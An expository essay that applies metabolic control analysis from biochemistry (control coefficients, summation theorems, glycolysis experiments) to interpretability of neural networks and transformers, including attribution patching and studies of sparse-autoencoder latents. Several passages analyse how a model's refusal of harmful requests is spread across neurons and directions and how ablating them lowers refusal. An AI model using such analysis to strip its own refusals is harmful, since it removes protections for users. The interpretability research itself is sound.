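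Suppose a shared series of reactions carries 100 units of material per minute, of which 90 go into protein and 10 into a product that an engineer wants to increase fivefold. The product's branch must carry 50 units, and the shared reactions must carry 90 + 50 = 140. The engineer multiplies the amount of every enzyme in the product's branch by 5 and of every shared enzyme by 1.4, and leaves the protein branch alone. Each reaction now runs at the required rate at the old metabolite concentrations, so the concentrations don't change, and neither the protein branch nor any feedback loop responds.

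The recipe requires only the fluxes, not control coefficients or elasticities, and it works for large changes as well as small ones. Its drawback is that it requires engineering every step back to the starting material, as well as any reactions that supply ATP or other helper molecules. Missing a step can lose much of the gain. *Control of Spatially Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Cellular Reaction Networks*, by Peletier, Westerhoff and Kholodenko, summarizes Kacser and Acerenza's result as showing that in almost any metabolic network, a large increase in one enzyme has little effect on the flux, while changing several together can raise it markedly.

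### Pathways where a few steps have most of the control

One exception is phosphofructokinase in *L. lactis* growing on the sugar maltose, where a fourteenfold increase in the enzyme raised the flux to lactic acid two- to threefold. Increasing the same enzyme had no effect in Schaaff's yeast.

The most systematic evidence for concentrated control comes from Tanner and colleagues' *Four Key Steps Control Glycolytic Flux in Mammalian Cells* (2018). In two cell lines, they overproduced the enzymes or transporters for each of the 12 steps from glucose import to lactate export, one step at a time. They found substantial control at four steps (glucose import, hexokinase, phosphofructokinase and lactate export) and none in lower glycolysis. When they activated Ras, a gene that drives many cancers, the cells quickly made more of the proteins for these four steps and glycolysis sped up. Human tumors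 also consistently have more of at least one protein for each of the four.

This experiment covers the entire route, including the two transport steps that many earlier studies of glycolysis left out. Control was shared among some of the 12 steps, rather than held by one enzyme or spread over all of them. Hexokinase and phosphofructokinase, the enzymes textbooks traditionally emphasized, mattered, as did two transporters.

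In theory, some enzymes can have no control at all. *'Slave' metabolites and enzymes. A rapid way of delineating metabolic control* (2000) describes a simple case, in which a metabolite affects the rate of only one enzyme. The connectivity theorem for that metabolite then has only one term, C × ε = 0. Since the enzyme responds to the metabolite, ε isn't zero, so C must be zero. Adding more of this enzyme lowers the metabolite's concentration and changes nothing else.

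### Why most mutations are recessive

Kacser and Burns (1981) used the idea of shared control to explain why most mutations are recessive. Animals and plants usually have two copies of each gene, and a mutation is recessive if an organism with one mutant copy and one normal copy looks normal. Over 90% of mutations are recessive, according to *The molecular basis of genetic dominance* (1994). Biologists had debated whether natural selection made them so.

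Kacser and Burns argued that selection isn't needed. A mutation that disables one of the two copies typically halves the amount of an enzyme. In an unbranched chain with simple kinetics, Small and Kacser's formula gives the flux that remains:

new flux / old flux = 1 / (1 + C)

If 20 enzymes share control of a pathway evenly, each has a control coefficient of 0.05, and halving the activity of one reduces the flux by about 5%. The flux would fall by half only if that enzyme were fully rate-limiting. This is why an organism with one working copy of the enzyme's gene looks almost normal, but one with no working copy doesn't, because the pathway stops.

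Critics objected that the argument depends on the enzymes' kinetics. Cornish-Bowden (1987) showed that the mutation need not be recessive if the maximum rates of successive enzymes decrease along the pathway. Kacser replied that this arrangement was unlikely to arise by chance. Savageau and Sorribas proposed feedback loops, interactions between enzymes and branched pathways as further exceptions, and Kacser disputed their models.

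In *The control of phenotype*, Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues objected to applying the summation theorem, which holds only for small changes, to mutations that halve an enzyme. They analyzed pathways of two enzymes that can become saturated. Suppose that both enzymes can process at most 100 units per minute and are running close to that limit. Adding more of one barely raises the flux, because the other is already near full capacity. But halving either one roughly halves the flux, so a mutation in one gene copy would have a large effect. The coefficients add up to nearly 0 when measured with increases and nearly 2 when measured with decreases. In their simulations, one enzyme had all the control over most of the range they examined, and a mutation that changed an enzyme's speed could shift control to the other.

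They also showed that the enzymes' coefficients don't add up to 1 if the starting material has to diffuse into the cell. This objection is weaker, because diffusion is a step that can limit the flux. Peletier and colleagues derived summation theorems that include diffusion.

The objection about large changes is sound, so the summation theorem alone cannot explain why mutations are recessive. The explanation also needs a flux curve that is nearly flat around the normal amount of enzyme. Porteous (2004), in *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics*, makes that curve central to his defense of the metabolic account. Many enzymes seem to have such a curve, including lactate dehydrogenase in *L. lactis*. But the critics can accept this and still argue that evolution made the curve flat. The high share of recessive mutations is compatible with both explanations.

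### How control depends on the cell and its state

Even for glycolysis, studies disagree about where control lies. *Computational Modeling of the Metabolic States Regulated by the Kinase Akt* collects results for several cell types, mostly from computer models. The table adds Tanner and colleagues' findings on mammalian cell lines and findings on the gut bacterium *E. coli* from *The return of metabolism*.

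| Cells | Steps with most control over glycolysis |
|---|---|
| Red blood cells | Use of ATP |
| Resting skeletal muscle | Release of sugar from glycogen, pyruvate kinase |
| Rat liver tumor cells | Glucose import, hexokinase, hexose phosphate isomerase |
| HeLa cells (human cancer) | Glucose import, hexokinase, breakdown of glycogen |
| Two mammalian cell lines | Glucose import, hexokinase, phosphofructokinase, lactate export |
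| *E. coli* | Demand for ATP |

Some of these differences are real differences between cells, but control can also shift within the same organism. In *L. lactis*, the demand for ATP has a great deal of control over glycolysis when the bacteria are not growing, but none while they are. In muscle, phosphofructokinase gains control when ATP use rises. *Dynamics and Control of the Central Carbon Metabolism in Hepatoma Cells* therefore treats a pattern of control as valid only for the cell type and physiological condition studied.

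Other differences come from what each model includes. *Virtual Cell and Metabolic Control Analysis* calculated coefficients for glycolysis with the concentrations of ATP and related molecules held constant. Hexokinase and phosphofructokinase then had nearly all the control, and deleting lower glycolysis from the model didn't change their coefficients. But when ATP is held constant, the cell's use of ATP can't have any control, and in models of red blood cells that include this use, it has the most. *Quantitative determinants of aerobic glycolysis identify flux through the enzyme GAPDH* computed coefficients across many simulated versions of glycolysis. Among the glycolytic enzymes, GAPDH had the most positive control on average, though it belongs to lower glycolysis, where Tanner and colleagues found none. Use of ATP had more influence than any of these enzymes.

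Experiments like these can show that four enzymes have a quarter of the control in a growing mold, or that four of 12 steps have substantial control in two cell lines, but not that control is always spread out. In most pathways nobody has measured every step, and the rest of the control could belong to many steps or to one.

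## Whether the theory applies to neural networks

A pathway's flux control coefficients add up to 1, so biochemists who have measured some of them can calculate how much control remains unaccounted for. If a language model's coefficients also had a fixed total, a researcher who had measured a few hundred neurons could do the same. Whether the coefficients have a fixed total depends on how the model's output changes when all its parts are scaled by the same factor.

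### Where the summation theorem comes from

In 1988 Giersch derived the summation theorem from a much older result, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, as DBK Group notes. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a factor α multiplies its value by α^k:

f(αe1, …, αen) = α^k f(e1, …, en)

The area of a rectangle has degree 2 in its sides, because doubling both sides quadruples the area. Kleijn, Krah and Hermsen (2018), in *Noise propagation in an integrated model of bacterial gene expression and growth*, get a sum rule from this equation by differentiating it with respect to α and then setting α to 1:

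e1 ∂f/∂e1 + … + en ∂f/∂en = k f

Dividing by f turns each term on the left into a control coefficient, so

C1 + … + Cn = k

Making one side of a rectangle 1% longer raises the area by 1%, so each side has a coefficient of 1. The two coefficients add up to 2, which is the area's degree in the side lengths. In a metabolic pathway, the flux has degree 1 in the enzymes and the metabolite concentrations have degree 0, so the coefficients add up to 1 for the flux and 0 for each concentration.

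Kleijn and colleagues add a case that resembles a transformer. Doubling every protein in a bacterium doubles the cell's size but leaves its relative growth rate unchanged. The growth rate therefore has degree 0, and its coefficients add up to 0. In their model, a protein's coefficient for growth is its coefficient for the flux minus its share of the cell's protein mass. A protein that contributes nothing to growth has a negative coefficient because it takes up room that useful proteins could fill. They cite an estimate that such proteins make up 25 to 40% of the protein in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so the useful proteins' coefficients must add up to between 0.25 and 0.40.

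Even in biochemistry, the sum of the control coefficients depends on the set-up. According to *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks*, the flux has degree 1 when fixed concentrations drive the pathway and no material enters at a fixed rate. If an experimenter feeds an unbranched chain at a fixed rate, the steady-state flux equals the feed rate regardless of enzyme activity, so every flux coefficient is 0.

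### Networks without normalization

The simplest network to test is made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Doubling its inputs therefore doubles its output. If the network has no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), doubling all the weights in one layer doubles everything downstream, including the final output. The output therefore has degree 1 in the weights of each layer, so the coefficients of each layer's weights add up to 1. ReLU has a kink at 0, so it has no ordinary derivative there, but *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends Euler's theorem to functions of this kind.

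An example network has an input of 1 and two hidden neurons, with input weights of 2 and 1 and output weights of 3 and 4. Its output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The first neuron supplies 6 of the 10, so its input and output weights each have a coefficient of 0.6. The second neuron's weights each have a coefficient of 0.4. The coefficients add up to 1 in each layer and 2 across the network. Adding a bias of 5 to the output raises it to 15. The output weights' coefficients then fall to 0.40 and 0.27, and the bias has the remaining 0.33.

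*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves this in a general form. Each weight's score is the weight multiplied by its gradient. In networks of ReLU-like neurons, the scores of the weights entering a hidden neuron, including its bias, have the same sum as the scores of the weights leaving it. The scores therefore have the same total over any set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output, such as a complete layer. Dividing the scores by the output turns them into control coefficients, which add up to 1 over any such set. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) contains a similar layer-by-layer result.

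This is the closest counterpart of the summation theorem in a neural network. Since every layer has the same total score, the average score in a layer is inversely proportional to the number of weights in it. Tanaka and colleagues confirmed this relationship in VGG-19, an image-recognition network, and used it to explain why some methods for shrinking networks fail. These methods delete the weights with the lowest gradient-based scores. Each weight in the largest layer has only a small share of the control, so the methods delete that layer's weights first and can remove the whole layer, which leaves the network untrainable.

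The total of 1 per layer also depends on the neurons' activation function. If each neuron squared its positive inputs, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple its neurons' outputs. In a network with two such layers and a linear output layer, the totals would be 1 for the output layer, 2 for the layer before it and 4 for the first. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that has no fixed degree. Raising a GELU neuron's input by 1% raises its output by 1.29% if the input is 1, but by only 1.01% if the input is 3. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin acknowledge in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) that the building blocks of modern networks are often not exactly homogeneous. They measure how far a block departs from homogeneity by the difference between the two sides of Euler's equation.

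### What normalization does to the total

Normalization is a bigger obstacle in language models. A typical transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before a layer uses it, and again before converting the final stream into scores for the possible next tokens. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the stream's numbers, while LayerNorm subtracts their average first. With either method, doubling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized output.

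When normalization cancels the scale of a set of weights, the network's output has degree 0 in those weights, so their coefficients add up to 0. Tanaka and colleagues show this for weights that feed into batch normalization, a related operation common in image networks. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) describes groups of weights in modern language models as exactly or approximately scale-invariant, which implies that their coefficients also add up to 0, exactly or approximately.

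There is little evidence on how close real models come to scale invariance. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, compared 24 weight matrices in a small GPT-style model with their gradients. If the matrices were scale-invariant, the cosine between each matrix and its gradient would be 0, and Li found averages within a few thousandths of 0. This fits the theory but is a weak test, because two unrelated random matrices of these sizes would typically have a cosine of 0.001 to 0.003 anyway. Li calls the result a single sanity check and lists biases and residual connections among the features that break exact invariance.

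Scaling every weight in a transformer at once gives another total. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that transformer encoders without biases have a degree of about 1, or about 2 when a linear classifier is applied to their output.

Interpretability researchers usually intervene on activations, however, so the sum that matters most to them is over contributions to the residual stream. No published paper appears to derive this sum, but the derivation is short. Call the final stream r and the contributions that make it up c1 to cn, counting the token's original vector and any biases. With RMSNorm, the difference D between the scores of two possible next tokens is

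D = constant × (w·r) / |r|

Here |r| is the length of the stream, and w is a fixed vector that depends on the two tokens. Multiplying every contribution by α multiplies both w·r and |r| by α, so D doesn't change. This means D has degree 0, so the coefficients of all the contributions add up to 0. The same is true with LayerNorm, and for each token's score or probability, if we ignore the tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero.

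Differentiating gives the coefficient of a single contribution:

Ci = (w·ci)/(w·r) − (r·ci)/(r·r)

This is the contribution's share of the score difference minus its share of the stream's squared length. Each kind of share adds up to 1 across all contributions. The formula has the same form as Kleijn and colleagues' growth rule, with length in place of protein mass. It covers only the direct effect on the final scores because it holds the other contributions fixed.

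Suppose the stream has only two numbers, w is (1, 0), and the two contributions are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), with a length of 5. The contribution (3, 0) supplies the whole score difference and 9/25 of the squared length, so its coefficient is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The contribution (0, 4) supplies none of the score difference, but its coefficient is −0.64 because it dilutes the other contribution, as a useless protein does in a bacterium.

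This dilution is large enough to matter in real models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing one head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, which amplifies everything else in it. Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much a head contributes to a score, ignores this change because it freezes the normalization scale, as *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the estimates for heads in GPT-2 were off by about half the size of the true direct effects on average. The estimates were exact in versions of the model without LayerNorm, where the scores are linear in the stream. In those versions, the coefficients for a score difference add up to 1 instead of 0, provided that the sum includes any constant terms. Fine-tuning a model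 to remove LayerNorm can therefore change the total without changing how concentrated control is.

No exact sum follows for the stream at earlier layers. Suppose someone doubles the entire stream just before layer 11 of a 30-layer model. Because of normalization, the heads in layer 11 receive the same input as before and add the same vector. But the stream is now twice as large, so when it reaches the neurons in layer 11, the heads' output is half as large relative to the rest of the stream. The effect on the neurons depends on their weights, and the difference carries through the remaining layers. The total can be any number and can vary from prompt to prompt.

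| Parts scaled together | Outcome | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All enzymes in a pathway | Flux | 1 |
| All proteins in a bacterium | Growth rate | 0 |
| One layer's weights in a ReLU network without biases | Output | 1 |
| Weights whose scale a normalization step cancels | Output | 0 |
| All contributions to a transformer's final stream | Difference between two scores | 0 |
| All contributions to the stream at an earlier layer | Difference between two scores | No fixed value |

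Westerhoff (2023), in *Summation Laws in Biological Systems*, points out that when coefficients add up to 0, a single process can't have all the control, because at least one other must have control of the opposite sign. A transformer's final stream can meet this constraint with one dominant component and a thousand negligible ones, or with a thousand components of similar influence. For example, splitting the contribution (0, 4) into 1,000 equal pieces gives each piece a coefficient of −0.00064 and leaves (3, 0) with 0.64.

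The control coefficients of a language model's components therefore need not add up to a fixed total, so measuring some of them doesn't show how much control the others have. Researchers can only find out how widely control is shared by measuring it, and to compare their measurements they need a way to summarize many coefficients in one number.

### Counting controllers

A convenient summary is the effective number of controllers, which is how many equal shares would give the same concentration of influence:

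N = (sum of the shares)² / (sum of the squared shares)

In the earlier chain of three enzymes, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, N is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. It would be 3 if the shares were equal and 1 if a single enzyme had all the control. Li uses the same formula, under the name participation rank, to count how many directions a weight matrix effectively uses.

N gives most of its weight to the largest shares, so it can hide a long tail of small ones. If one neuron has half of the influence and 50 others have 1% each, N is only 3.9, although removing the four most influential neurons would leave 47% of the influence in place. Negative coefficients are also a problem. For the coefficients 0.64 and −0.64, N is 0 controllers, which makes no sense. Researchers can use absolute values instead, which gives 2, but N then reflects only the relative sizes of the effects and ignores that they cancel.

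### How the choice of units changes the answer

N also depends on what the researcher counts. Enzymes are separate molecules, so biochemists seldom have to decide what the parts of a pathway are, but interpretability researchers do because they can count neurons, coordinates of the residual stream, or any directions they choose.

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The size of a neuron's activation therefore has no meaning by itself. This favors control coefficients, since a 1% change in activation is the same change at either scale.

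*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a result by Ashkboos and colleagues showing that rotating the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, and adjusting the weights to match, does not change the function the model computes. Each coordinate after the rotation is a mixture of the old ones, so counting how many coordinates control a behavior reveals little about the model. Neurons are more plausible as natural parts, because each applies its nonlinear function separately, and mixing them would normally change what the network computes.

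Even with neurons, the same network can be described as having either concentrated or distributed control. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 neurons, each with an activation of 1. Raising one neuron by 1% raises the output from 100 to 100.01, so each neuron has a coefficient of 0.01, and the effective number of controllers is 100. The direction that gives all 100 neurons equal weight has a coefficient of 1, because raising the activations' value along it by 1% raises every neuron, and therefore the output, by 1%. Directions at right angles to it have no effect on the output, so counting by direction gives one controller.

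"One direction controls the output" and "100 neurons share control" can both be true. For a given prompt, almost any smooth output has a single controlling direction, the gradient. A small push along the gradient changes the output most, and small pushes at right angles to it have almost no effect. Finding such a direction is therefore notable only when the same one works across many prompts.

A researcher can mistake several mechanisms for one. Suppose the 100 neurons are divided into four groups of 25, and each of four kinds of harmful request activates only its own group, setting every neuron in it to 1. The model's tendency to refuse a request is the sum over that group. A researcher who averages over all four kinds finds the direction that weights all 100 neurons equally. Pushing along it increases refusal of every kind of request, half as much as an equally long push along that kind's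 own direction, which might suggest that a single mechanism controls refusal. But removing the average direction on a request of one kind lowers the sum only from 25 to 18.75, because three quarters of the sum comes from activity outside that direction.

| What the researcher counts | One kind of request | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 100 |
| Directions | 1 | 4 |

A better test would be to remove the direction for one kind of request and see whether the model still refuses the other kinds. This invented network would still refuse them. If all four kinds used the same neurons, refusal would weaken for all of them. Joad and colleagues found that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them has much the same effect, which shows that this ambiguity also arises in real models.

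Scientists have seen a similar pattern when fitting complicated models to data. They call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the others. The important combinations usually mix many parameters, so the data may not determine any single parameter even when the model predicts well. For example, the flux through the three-step chain of reactions depends only on the total resistance, so raising one resistance by 1 and lowering another by 1 does not change the flux. Measuring only the flux could therefore determine the total but not the individual resistances.

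To find the important combinations of parameters, modelers usually combine the sensitivities of all the predictions they compare with data and look for combinations that matter across the whole set. An interpretability researcher could count the important directions in a language model the same way, using gradients from many prompts. If one direction accounted for nearly all of the gradients' combined size, that direction would be enough to control the behavior across prompts, at least for small pushes. In the invented network, the method would find four equally important directions.

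### Other differences between cells and networks

Biochemists have other reasons to expect shared control, but these come from chemistry and mostly have no counterpart in a language model. Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, recommends taking such comparisons "with a big grain of salt". One obstacle he mentions is that many systems-biology methods for finding recurring patterns of connections assume sparse networks. A neuron in a transformer can read from the whole residual stream, whereas an enzyme usually responds to a few substances. Olah also compares neurons that respond to several unrelated things with genes that have several unrelated effects. Westerhoff's derivation, by contrast, assumes that a specific protein catalyzes each process and that the proteins work independently. Changing one neuron is therefore more like changing a protein that takes part in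 several pathways than like changing one enzyme.

A metabolic pathway also conserves material, which is why its branches compete. In a transformer, many components can read the same direction in the residual stream without using it up. They compete only in limited ways, for example through normalization, or because the weights an attention head assigns to different tokens must add up to 1. The totals that Tanaka and colleagues found resemble a conserved flow of material, but they are sums of computed scores.

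A transformer also does not settle into a steady state. The connectivity theorem depends on enzymes adjusting to the steps both before and after them. While a transformer computes its scores for the next token, later layers can respond to earlier ones but not the other way around. The theorem therefore has no direct counterpart, and compensation can happen only downstream of an intervention.

Control coefficients don't require a steady state. *Mathematical modeling of intracellular signaling pathways* describes coefficients for the peak strength and average duration of a signal in a cell, and DBK Group notes that the period of an oscillation can have them too. But Westerhoff derives the sum rules for changing quantities from the fact that a cell's behavior can't depend on whether an observer measures time in hours or minutes. A transformer's layers have no reaction rates, so that argument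 doesn't apply to them.

A flux can rise or fall smoothly, whereas a model usually either refuses a request or complies. Suppose the choice depends on D, the score of a refusing first word minus the score of a complying one, and that these are the only two words in play. The probability of refusal is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

If 100 neurons each add 0.08 to D, the log-odds of refusal, then D is 8 and the model refuses 99.97% of the time. Removing one neuron lowers the refusal probability by about 0.003 percentage points, and removing 50 lowers it only to 98%. On a borderline request, where other components reduce D to 0.4, removing ten of the same neurons lowers the probability from 60% to 40%. Small interventions on clear-cut requests can therefore make each neuron seem to have almost no effect, even though the neurons together keep the model refusing.

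Measuring D instead of the probability avoids this problem, but D can be zero or negative, unlike the flux in a working pathway, and percentage changes become enormous when D is near zero. A researcher can report the change in D rather than the percentage change. For contributions to the final stream, these changes still add up to 0, because Euler's equation does not require dividing by D.

Finally, each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a change to one token can affect the rest of the reply. If a small intervention changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure", the model may go on to comply even after the intervention has stopped. Later tokens can also reverse an intervention's effect, for instance when a model starts to comply and then refuses. A feature's coefficient for the next token can therefore greatly overstate or understate its control over the whole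 reply.

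## How causal influence is spread over neurons and features

Tanner and colleagues could test all 12 steps of glycolysis one at a time, but a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a language model can have a million latents. Testing a single latent means running the model again on every prompt, so researchers usually use gradients to estimate how influence is spread over a whole layer.

### How attribution patching works

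The exact method is activation patching. A researcher replaces one unit's activation, reruns the rest of the model and records how much the output changes. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, this takes 16,384 reruns per prompt. Attribution patching approximates all of them with two runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record each unit's activation a and an output F, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
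2. Choose a replacement value a′ for each unit. This can be its activation on a contrasting prompt, which takes a second run, or simply zero.
3. Run the backward pass from F. It gives the gradient ∂F/∂a for every unit at once, meaning how fast F would change if that activation changed slightly and the later layers responded.
4. Multiply the gradient by the size of the replacement:

predicted change in F = (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

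If the replacement is zero, attribution patching predicts a change of −a × ∂F/∂a. A control coefficient is (a/F) × ∂F/∂a, so the two differ only in sign and in the division by F. In the earlier ReLU network with two neurons, the first neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3, so the predicted effect of removing it is to lower the output by 6. Dividing 6 by the output of 10 gives the neuron's control coefficient, 0.6.

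That prediction is exact because the output of this small network is linear in the neuron's activation. Attribution patching can be badly wrong when the output is not linear. In the earlier example of a clear-cut harmful request, the probability of refusal is so close to 100% that its gradient is nearly zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing all 100 neurons would lower the refusal rate from 99.97% to 99.70%, but it would fall to 50%. If the researcher measures the log-odds instead, the prediction is exact again.

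### Latents that correlate with a behavior

Researchers often choose latents to steer because they are active when the behavior occurs, without estimating their influence on it. Changing such latents may have little effect, as Guo, Li and Chen found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. For each selected latent, they fitted a line that predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the activations' value along the latent's direction at the last token. They then compared the line's slope with the attribution, which is the effect of a small push, as estimated from the gradients.

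In the median case, the attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model, so correlation overstated the effect of an intervention by a factor of roughly 22 to 36. The attributions were accurate for small pushes, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect of 1.00 in all four models.

Guo and colleagues also ablated latents one at a time and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. When the likelihood changed, the gradients predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, and the fitted lines in only 17 to 35%. This comparison slightly understates the lines' accuracy, because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. About a third of the latents selected in GPT-2 and the Gemma models affected the answer even though their lines predicted almost no change. Nearly all of these latents are never active at the last token, the only one the lines take into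 account.

A correlation can also mislead in a simpler way. Suppose two numbers in the activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that number alone doesn't change the output. Because the two numbers are equal on every prompt, we can only tell which one affects the output by intervening to change one without the other.

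Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often correlation ranks a less effective latent first. A better test uses prompts that weren't used to select the latents. In that test, sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task. They outperformed sets chosen by a more elaborate correlational method in only three of the four models. Similarly, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer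 the model.

Attribution is reliable only over a limited range. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by as much as a latent's highest observed value, the predicted direction was nearly always right. At five times that value, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Steering can go well beyond a latent's observed range, as it did in the experiment that Che and Li reexamined.

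### How many latents have influence

To count the important directions in a layer, Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, combine gradients from many prompts. For each prompt, a matrix J holds the derivative of every next-token score with respect to every number in the residual stream at that layer. Averaging JᵀJ over many texts gives a matrix whose eigenvalues show how strongly the scores respond to pushes along a set of perpendicular directions. After scaling the eigenvalues λ so that they add up to 1, the causal dimensionality is

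κ = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If k directions matter equally and the others don't matter, κ equals k. κ can't exceed the stream's number of dimensions, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

Sarkar and Deka estimated that calculating κ directly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so they didn't do it. They used SAEs of seven sizes, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On 200 texts, they scored each latent by the average absolute value of its activation times its gradient, taking the gradient of a measure of how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted a latent as causally active if its score passed a fixed threshold.

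As the SAE grew 64-fold, the number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of causally active latents grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, and the effective number of controllers, calculated from all the scores without a threshold, stayed at about 280. So a larger dictionary mostly adds latents that have little influence. An effective number of 280 is small compared with the number of active latents, even in the smallest SAE, but it is far too large to expect one latent to control what the model writes next.

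The starting count of 328 is not a discovery. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that exactly 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE would pass, and 2% of 16,384 is 328. They acknowledge that for the same reason it means little that a larger Gemma model also has 328. What they measured is how the count changes as the SAE grows, and this depends on the threshold:

| Threshold, relative to the one they chose | Growth in causally active latents |
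|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 12.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.35-fold |
| 3 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 4.4-fold |

Before the test, Sarkar and Deka had required the number of causally active latents to grow less than tenfold at four of the five thresholds, and they report that the result failed this requirement. At the loosest threshold, the number of causally active latents grew faster than the number of active ones. They attribute this to noise among the weakest scores. That may be right, but many latents with small real effects would also appear at the loose thresholds.

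The choice of SAEs matters even more. The main result uses SAEs that all have the same average number of latents active per token. In the standard series for the same model, this average varies with SAE size, and the count of causally active latents rose from 328 to 28,801. Matching the SAEs on this average is the fairer comparison, but even then the count fell to 171 in the third-smallest SAE before recovering.

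Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to the four largest SAEs and estimated κ at 1,990, or 86% of the stream's dimensions. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and more than half of it lies above the theoretical maximum of 2,304, so it is unclear whether the model's output depends on most directions in the stream or on a quarter of them. The estimate of 280 doesn't settle this, because it summarizes the scores of latents, and several latents can share a direction.

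Their scores also agree poorly with ablation. On a sample of 1,000 latents, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. The correlation with the effects of setting latents to zero was only 0.36, even though activation times gradient is supposed to approximate those effects. A latent can evidently rank high for small changes and much lower for complete removal.

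### The heavy tail

Ablation effects are also unevenly distributed. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated latents one at a time in nine SAEs for Gemma models and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In samples of 300 latents, the 15 with the largest effects (5%) accounted for between 36% and 73% of the total effect. The largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median. These shares correspond, by the formula for the effective number of controllers, to at most about 99 controllers per 300 latents in the most even SAE and 28 in the least even.

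Only a handful of latents make up the far end of the distribution. The strongest one that Noël found makes the model more likely to write the letter k, and its effect is 12 times that of the second strongest. In a comparison of one SAE with a baseline, leaving out one latent of 240 changed the ratio of the two variances from 42 to 7. Samples of this size are therefore unreliable for measuring the strongest effects. A random sample of 300 latents from an SAE with 16,384 has less than a 2% chance of including any particular one.

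The size of a latent's effect also depends heavily on where in the text researchers measure it, much as an enzyme's share of control depends on the state of the cell. Most researchers ablate a latent at the token where it is most active. When Noël measured latents at several tokens each, the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variation in the results, more than the choice of latent and the choice of SAE combined. Matching latents from two SAEs for the same model often peak at different tokens. In the 15 pairs of SAEs that Noël compared, only 30 to 48% of matching latents peaked at the same one.

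Many of the effects oppose one another. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablating a latent made the model's top next token more likely. The 280 and the 36 to 73% both come from measures that ignore an effect's sign, so they don't show this.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few members have a large part of the total and a great many share the rest. Control distributed this way is neither concentrated in a few latents nor spread evenly. Suppose 5% of the latents in an SAE of 16,384, or about 820, have half of the influence. Each of them then has on average 19 times the influence of a latent in the remaining 95%. A researcher who looks for strong latents will find some quickly, but suppressing all 820 would still leave half of the influence in place if the effects simply added up.

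Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found no small set of features that stood out in a 27-million-parameter model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read facts about the puzzle from the model's activations with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Removing SAE features did more damage, but removing the 50 top-ranked features was no more harmful than removing 50 random features. Either influence in this model is spread widely, or the ranking failed to find the features that matter. The result is weak evidence about language models because this model repeatedly refines a whole solution instead of writing text.

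### The dispute over neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, while SAE latents belong to a second network, and their number depends on how large someone chose to make it. Most interpretability researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis because they respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was premature. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative, and Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind the estimate preliminary, and he notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation may be and still count.

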